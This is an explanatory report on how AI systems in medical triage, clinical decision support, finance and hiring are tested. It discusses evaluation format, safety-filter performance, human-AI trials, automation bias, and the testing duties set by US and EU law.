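In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They gave one variant of each of the 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original wording or a version rewritten to sound like a patient, and asked for a letter or a free-text answer. Two model judges converted the free-text answers to letters. The last column covers the two asthma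 and two ketoacidosis cases that the original 52% figure was based on.

| Wording and answer format | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across formats, but the rate of missed emergencies tripled. A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the format hardly mattered.

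Models sometimes look safer when they answer in free text. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, three models chose the emergency option in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a lettered answer. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Answer format therefore affects the results of triage tests, as it does in fairness tests, but which format makes a model look safer depends on the case and the model.

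### Does same-day advice count as a miss?

The four-level scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. When a model's advice was to be seen that day, the judges usually chose the 24–48 hour level, which counted as under-triage. Every free-text "miss" in the four emergency cases was rated at this level.

For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now and get seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. A physician who reviewed two of the disputed answers judged both safe, but Ramaswamy and colleagues regard even mild ketoacidosis as an emergency by definition. The conditional advice could work for a patient who follows every step, but someone who remembers only "get seen today" might wait too long. A study of whether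 patients act on such advice in time would help settle the disagreement.

This dispute does not explain the original result. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not need a judge to interpret free text, because ChatGPT Health itself chose the "24–48 hours" option. In the explanations they published, it also recommended prompt medical evaluation, not immediate emergency care.

The two asthma cases were less clearly emergencies. In the version with measurements, the patient had raised carbon dioxide in the blood and a peak flow (a measure of how fast a person can breathe out) of 62% of their personal best, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret as signs of approaching respiratory failure. The other version left out the measurements but kept the emergency label, although the patient could still speak in full sentences. The physician reviewing cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think emergency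 care was the only defensible answer for these cases.

The follow-up also tested different systems, because ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region. They instead used six general models through the developers' programming interfaces. None was GPT-5 mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health according to the original study's log. Even GPT-5 mini could have behaved differently outside ChatGPT Health.

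Even the 17% and 52% figures for the original prompt are not directly comparable, because the follow-up used only one of the 16 variants of each case. In that variant, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies, or 25%. That figure probably understates its miss rate, because this was the only variant in which it sent the asthma patient whose case included no measurements to the emergency department.

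Ramaswamy and colleagues' results show that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 and with their prompt, usually advised too little urgency for one kind of asthma attack and sometimes did so for ketoacidosis. They do not show that it misses half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the measured under-triage rate depends strongly on format, but because each format produced new answers, they could not separate the effect of the advice from that of the scoring. An earlier version of their paper suggested that natural conversation improved triage, but they withdrew this general claim after the larger experiment did not support it.

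OpenAI called the original study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" in a statement to Healthcare Brew (2026). It told Medical Economics that it had built the service for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The follow-up study partly supports this objection. In 60% of free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model did not have. A question for the patient appeared in 37% of the answers, but neither study allowed the patient to reply.

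Peer reviewers had raised a similar objection, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged the forced choice as a limitation. They argued that real patients would give less complete information, so real performance was unlikely to be better. That would be true only if missing information lowered performance more than follow-up questions improved it, which neither study tested.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, missed warning signs or referrals less often than both older models and physicians who wrote their own answers. Other physicians graded the 3,500 answers. This is evidence of improvement, but it comes from OpenAI and does not show how the newer model would handle the disputed cases.

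### Safety filters in financial services

Many deployers add a safety filter, a separate model that checks requests and answers for unsafe content. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers from the financial data company Bloomberg, tests whether general-purpose filters recognise risks specific to finance.

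One study defined 14 categories of risk. Some, such as offensive language, apply in most industries. Others are specific to finance, including market manipulation, sharing non-public information, and recommending a particular investment or broker. People with backgrounds in finance, security and AI engineering then tried to provoke unsafe behaviour from several question-answering systems. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the resulting requests as unsafe.

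The researchers ran four filters with their default instructions, then again with the financial categories added. They also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag.

| Filter | Unsafe requests caught, default | Unsafe requests caught, categories added | Ordinary questions flagged, categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
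| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

With default instructions, the filters caught at most 22% of unsafe requests and 1% to 12% of the systems' unsafe answers. Adding the financial categories helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged nearly a third of ordinary questions. Even a much lower false-alarm rate can make a filter impractical. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests will block about 100 of them for every malicious request it receives.

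Some misses were predictable because the filters weren't designed for finance. But the filters also caught only 23% to 46% of requests about subjects such as violence, weapons and self-harm, which they were supposed to recognise. Financial firms therefore can't rely on a filter's published score without testing the filter on their own users' requests.

The filters are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study covered investment and trading, not consumer lending, and only 10 of the unsafe requests involved discrimination, so it provides little evidence on whether a filter would catch discriminatory advice on a loan.

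### How one error spreads

An early error can also affect every later step in a decision. Neumann and Singh describe an imaginary support chatbot for employees. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed after a stressful day, and the system retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service wrongly classifies this as a mental health crisis, another model writes a response based on that classification, and the system files a formal workplace health report.

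Suppose employees send such a system 10,000 messages a month, 20 of them from people in crisis. If the classifier catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, it will open about 118 cases, about 100 of them for people who are not in crisis. A test of only the model that writes the responses would not reveal these errors, even if that model handled real crises perfectly.

Similarly, if a lender's model misreads an applicant's payslip, the wrong income may pass into a summary, an affordability check and finally the underwriter's decision. If each of five steps is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole process is right only about 90% of the time. In practice, the steps are rarely independent, and a later check may catch an error or make it worse.

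Gehrmann and colleagues warn that if many financial firms rely on the same model, its bias towards certain investments could affect the whole market. Their filter tests would not detect this, because each answer might look reasonable on its own.

A tester can measure how errors spread within one organisation by planting a known mistake, such as a wrong income figure, and recording which later steps correct it, repeat it or act on it.

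## Do people decide better with a model's help?

When a person makes the final decision, a test of the model alone covers only part of the process. The decision also depends on what the person tells the model, whether they notice its mistakes, and whether they act on its good advice.

### Why accurate advice may not help

Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, while a doctor working alone is right in 75%. With the model's advice, the doctor is right in 80% of the cases where the model is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. The doctor's overall accuracy is:

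0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.75

The doctor is no more accurate with the model's help, even though the model is much more accurate than the doctor. If the doctor had been right in 95% of the cases where the model was right, overall accuracy would have risen to 88.5%. Testing the model alone measures only its own 90% accuracy. Researchers have to watch people use the model to measure how often they are right when the model is right and when it is wrong.

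According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, researchers in an early trial, published in 2024, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using their usual resources, either with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

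Researchers can measure the combined effect in a randomised trial by assigning cases at random, so that each doctor handles some with the model and some without. If using the model might change how a doctor handles the cases without it, they can randomise doctors instead.

### Members of the public asking about symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran such a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read invented cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and imagined the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

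The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using each model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the model users succeeded, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, and only 43% of all answers on this were right.

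The table shows that much of the loss occurred before the participant made a decision. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

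Participants were also hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants' final lists were shorter, but only 39% of the conditions on them were relevant.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different cases than real people did. This is a serious problem for the many safety tests that use simulated users.

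All three models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better on their own, but that doesn't show how much better people would do with them. Many of the tests of newer models described in the last section used scripted cases or simulated users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a more recent study, also had no human users. It tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but it and the other two sometimes understated how urgently patients needed care.

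Ranji concludes in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage, based on the trial and the ChatGPT Health study. Bean and colleagues' results support a weaker conclusion, that these older chatbots were no better or worse than a web search at helping people choose care.

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, instead of a doctor. In 2024, the company added a button to its record system that sent a clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and returned advice.

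In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had used the button. The advice was mostly good and followed local guidelines in 99% of cases. But in 115 consultations (7.8%) it contained an actively harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes at least in part. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

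The clinicians' first notes contained a safety problem in 547 consultations. After seeing the model's advice, clinicians fully or partly corrected the problem in 118 of these. In another 362, they kept a potentially harmful plan although the model had given helpful guidance. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%).

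That comparison may exaggerate how readily clinicians accepted bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model failing to object to a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow good advice. Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all consultations, so some of the difference may reflect a tendency to leave plans as they were. The review also had no control group, so it can't show whether patients got better care with the model than without it.

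A larger study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), compared clinicians with and without the model across 39,849 visits. It reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. These are errors in the care that clinicians recorded, so the study did not establish whether patients recovered more often.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. By then the tool, still based on GPT-4o, checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who saw the advice for some patients might learn from it and treat the others differently.

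Research assistants, who did not know which group a patient was in, telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a value below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure in the AI group.

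### How the adjusted result can reverse

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted figure favours the model. Both can be correct. Suppose two clinics took part, and patients at Clinic X were generally sicker:

| | Failures with the model | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
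| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The model reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful overall because most of the patients it was used for came from the clinic with sicker people. An adjusted analysis removes this distortion by mainly comparing patients within the same clinic.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their trial, but a plausible cause is that some clinics supplied a larger share of one group than of the other. Zimmerman supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. Randomly assigning 103 clinicians balances the groups less reliably than randomly assigning 9,000 patients would. In 14 of the 16 clinics, the estimated effect favoured the model.

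The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, but it is not evidence of a benefit on its own, because its interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports a "23% decrease" in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted reduction in odds, and a reader could easily miss that the AI group had more failures in absolute terms.

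### Better notes without a detected benefit

The model improved the clinicians' notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high in the AI group. The result for diagnoses was similar.

Better plans may have had little effect on treatment failure because only about 2% of patients had one. Suppose the model improved the plan for 10% of patients, and 2% of those patients would otherwise have had a treatment failure. Even if the better plans prevented all of those failures, there would be only 2 fewer per 1,000 patients. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a much larger fall, from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

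The notes may also have improved more than the care did, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record without examining the patient more carefully. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Agweyu and colleagues suggest other reasons for the null result, including the network's already high standards and the short follow-up.

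Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 195 and partly followed 573. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved advice they had rated as safe.

The trial was too small to measure rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut these events by more than half or nearly doubled them. If it caused one extra death per 10,000 consultations, there would be about a 63% chance of no such deaths among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom a wrong recommendation could be especially dangerous.

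### Trials with clearer benefits

Other trials found that models improved doctors' decisions. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 past patients who might have had an inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

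In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 12 physicians choose treatments for 161 patients with suspected stroke, with or without advice from DeepSeek-R1. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors interview simulated patients by voice. In some of the 260 consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses.

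| Trial | Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Assessments with a clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | Assessments missing important content | 37.4% | 17.8% |
| Yan and colleagues | Treatment choices that matched the hospital team's | 73.1% | 88.6% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among up to three given | 62.3% | 74.6% |

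These gains are large, but none of the three trials measured whether patients did better. This matters because the decisions clinicians recorded in Kenya also improved, with no detectable effect on patients. Each of the three trials involved few doctors, and in the cardiology trial and the simulated consultations, some of the researchers worked for the system's developer.

The benefit seems to depend on how much the doctor already knows. In the stroke study, accuracy rose from 60% to 85% among junior doctors who were not stroke specialists, and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models' suggestions helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. When the suggestions were biased, the less-experienced physicians lost much of the gain.

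### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how well a real product performs.

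Generative models might make the problem worse, because they can present a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose. The review calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a model's explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Counting how often people agree with wrong advice overstates automation bias, because some would have made the same mistake unaided. Cusacovich and colleagues therefore ran the assistant in the background even when the doctor could not see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if they could not. The difference of 17 percentage points is the best estimate of the assistant's influence, but it was not statistically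 significant.

The opposite error is to ignore good advice, as the Kenyan clinicians often did. This is harder to notice because the outcome is the same as it would have been without the model. Efforts to reduce one error can increase the other. For example, warning clinicians that the model makes mistakes might lead them to reject more of its correct advice. Whether a given level of trust does more good than harm therefore depends on how often the model is right.

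### Reviewers who see biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased résumé screener. The researchers recruited US adults online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios from the 528 participants with usable data. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

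Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in three real language models. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Because participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, they always chose both from one group and one from the other. The first column of figures below shows how often they chose both white candidates for high-status jobs, as estimated by Wilson and colleagues' statistical model. The selection rates and impact ratios follow from that column.

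| Recommendations | Both white candidates chosen | White selection rate | Non-white selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 49% | 74% | 76% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% | 55% | 95% | 0.57 |

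Without AI, participants treated the groups almost equally. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly, and their choices would have failed the four-fifths rule. They resisted severe bias only slightly. In an exploratory analysis, even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them.

Following the AI's recommendations was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in real hiring. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants who deferred to the AI lost little or nothing in candidate quality. Most participants were also not experienced recruiters, and none would have to work with the people they chose. A recruiter who knows the job might override a recommendation for a visibly weaker candidate. But many real applicants are close in quality, and a biased recommendation could most easily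 decide the result in those cases.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before choosing candidates. These participants chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that including such tests in hiring training may reduce bias, but the evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

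### Is human review a safeguard?

Many rules on automated decisions require a person to review them. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers who ran the hiring experiment, argues that such requirements fall short because people can't adequately identify and correct AI bias. One simulated experiment is enough to show that an employer can't assume review works, but not that review never works.

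Reviewers are best at catching errors that are visible in a single case, such as a suggested drug that conflicts with an allergy on the patient's chart. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' trial, AMIE reported a heart abnormality that didn't exist, then withdrew the claim when a cardiologist questioned it directly. Bias often becomes visible only across many cases. If a screener recommends two suitable white applicants for one job, the recommendation may look reasonable, and the problem appears only when someone counts the recommendations across hundreds of jobs. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't do that.

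Even for visible errors, how often staff overrule a model is a poor measure of whether review works. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrules 10. A reviewer who picks them at random will correct about one wrong recommendation and reject about nine good ones. A careful reviewer might correct eight wrong ones and reject two good ones. Both have an override rate of 10%, so telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

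Reviewing a tool's advice also takes time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda Health, told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She also described an alert that led her to find signs of a heart defect in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. A tool that points out possible mistakes may be useful to a clinician that busy, even though she has little time to check the tool for mistakes.

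### Effects on different groups

Human review can also make a fair model's results unfair. Suppose a lender's model recommends rejecting 40 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. If underwriters reverse 15 rejections in group A but only 2 in group B, the approval rates are 75% and 62%, an impact ratio of 0.83. A paired-profile test of the model would show no bias, because the underwriters' decisions caused the entire gap.

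To detect such effects, a trial has to compare how much the model changes outcomes in each group. The Kenyan trial found no evidence that the model's effect varied by age or sex, but it recorded only 196 treatment failures and was too small to detect even a modest overall effect. If half the patients are women, the estimated difference between the effects on men and women has about twice the standard error of the overall effect. A trial therefore needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference between the sexes as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

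In the cardiology trial, specialists checked each assessment for demographic bias and rated the two groups of assessments equally. Those ratings apply to the text of each assessment, so they do not show whether the model helped every group of patients equally. Wilson and colleagues measured selection by race, but they chose the direction and size of the screener's bias themselves. Their results show how people respond to a biased screener, but not how much bias a real one would add to an employer's decisions.

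## What testing do laws and regulators require?

Few laws require organisations to run the kinds of test described so far. Most forbid an outcome, such as discrimination, and leave the organisation to decide how to check for it. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, none of which sets a minimum sample size.

| Rule | Must anyone test? | Metric | Pass mark | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
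| Title VII, US employment | No | None in the statute | None | No |
| New York City, hiring | Yes, every year | Selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios | None | Yes |
| California, hiring | No, but testing counts as evidence | None | None | No |
| Illinois, hiring | No | None | None | No |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | No | None | None | No |
| EU AI Act, hiring and credit, from December 2027 | Yes, the provider | Provider chooses | Provider chooses | No |
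| US fair-lending law | No | None | None | No |
| US bank guidance on models | Does not cover generative models | – | – | – |
| US medical device law | Usually, the manufacturer | Depends on the device | Depends on the device | No, but the regulator reviews the evidence for riskier devices |

### Federal employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991.

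*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes a disparate impact case as having up to three steps. The applicant must first identify a neutral-looking practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs without such an effect.

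An employer defending a résumé screener would need selection rates at the first step, evidence at the second that the screener picks better workers, and a comparison with other screeners at the third. Title VII does not require the employer to collect any of this before using the screener.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible", as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) describes an internal memo in which EEOC staff were told to close almost all pending charges based only on unintentional discrimination by the end of September 2025. According to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, the agency will not start or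 continue a lawsuit based on disparate impact alone.

The order did not change the statute, so applicants can still sue and state agencies can still bring cases. But a rejected applicant knows only their own result. To calculate selection rates, they need records held by the employer or its supplier, which the EEOC could previously have demanded during an investigation.

The EEOC also projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep their own interpretation, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan. Without the guidelines, employers would lose the main federal explanation of how to show that a selection method is job-related, but they would still have to show it in court.

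### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched US lawsuit over automated hiring. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, and three other applicants later joined. They allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them by race, age and disability.

The case matters for testing because it may make a supplier liable as well as the employer. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. However, it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination. Workday has argued that federal age discrimination law does not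 protect job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that view, but the district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted parts of Workday's motion to dismiss but allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a link to the state, because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools there. The judge did not rule on whether the tools discriminated.

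A later ruling on evidence may have more effect on testing. According to the employment law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), the court found that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data because it did not have enough control over that data. The contracts gave customers ownership of the data and let Workday disclose it only in narrow circumstances. The court also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's internal bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

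A supplier can therefore test its product thoroughly and keep the results from both the applicants and the court. This may encourage suppliers to test, since a bad result is less likely to be used against them. But a buyer can't assume it will see the results unless its contract requires the supplier to share them.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is the main US law that specifies a calculation for measuring bias. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

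For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant who sues. The audit does not cover age or disability, and it does not test whether the tool identifies good workers.

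The law also covers only tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assist or replace human judgement. A model that only summarises résumés would probably not be covered. An employer can sometimes rely on an audit that uses other employers' data. As the pymetrics records showed, pooled figures can look acceptable even when individual jobs have large gaps.

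Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some employers without a report may not have used a covered tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law, which makes the law hard to enforce.

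Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's employment rules on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, do not require employers to test for bias. But if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tested carefully has a better defence, though the rules do not define what counts as careful.

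Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. The law does not require testing, but because it covers effects as well as intent, an employer that never calculates selection rates may break it without knowing.

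Colorado came closest to a general duty to test. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments and take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced the act on May 14, 2026, before those duties took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

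Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on jobs and health care. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, it focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law relies partly on human reviewers but does not require anyone to measure whether they correct the tool's mistakes.

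### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. These duties already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that this year's amendments did not delay them. None of these duties requires a developer to test how its model ranks job applicants.

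The rules on high-risk uses are much more relevant to hiring and credit. They apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, examine its data for bias, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and state that accuracy in the instructions. The act does not specify the metric or the appropriate level. For hiring and credit systems, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

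Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Lenders that assess creditworthiness and public bodies must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers do not have to.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The main reasons the regulation gives for the delay are that the technical standards and the national bodies that will oversee compliance were late.

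Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the standards as a way to translate the law into concrete work processes. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. Until the standards are ready, providers have to work out for themselves which tests are appropriate under the law's general duties, and a regulator may later disagree.

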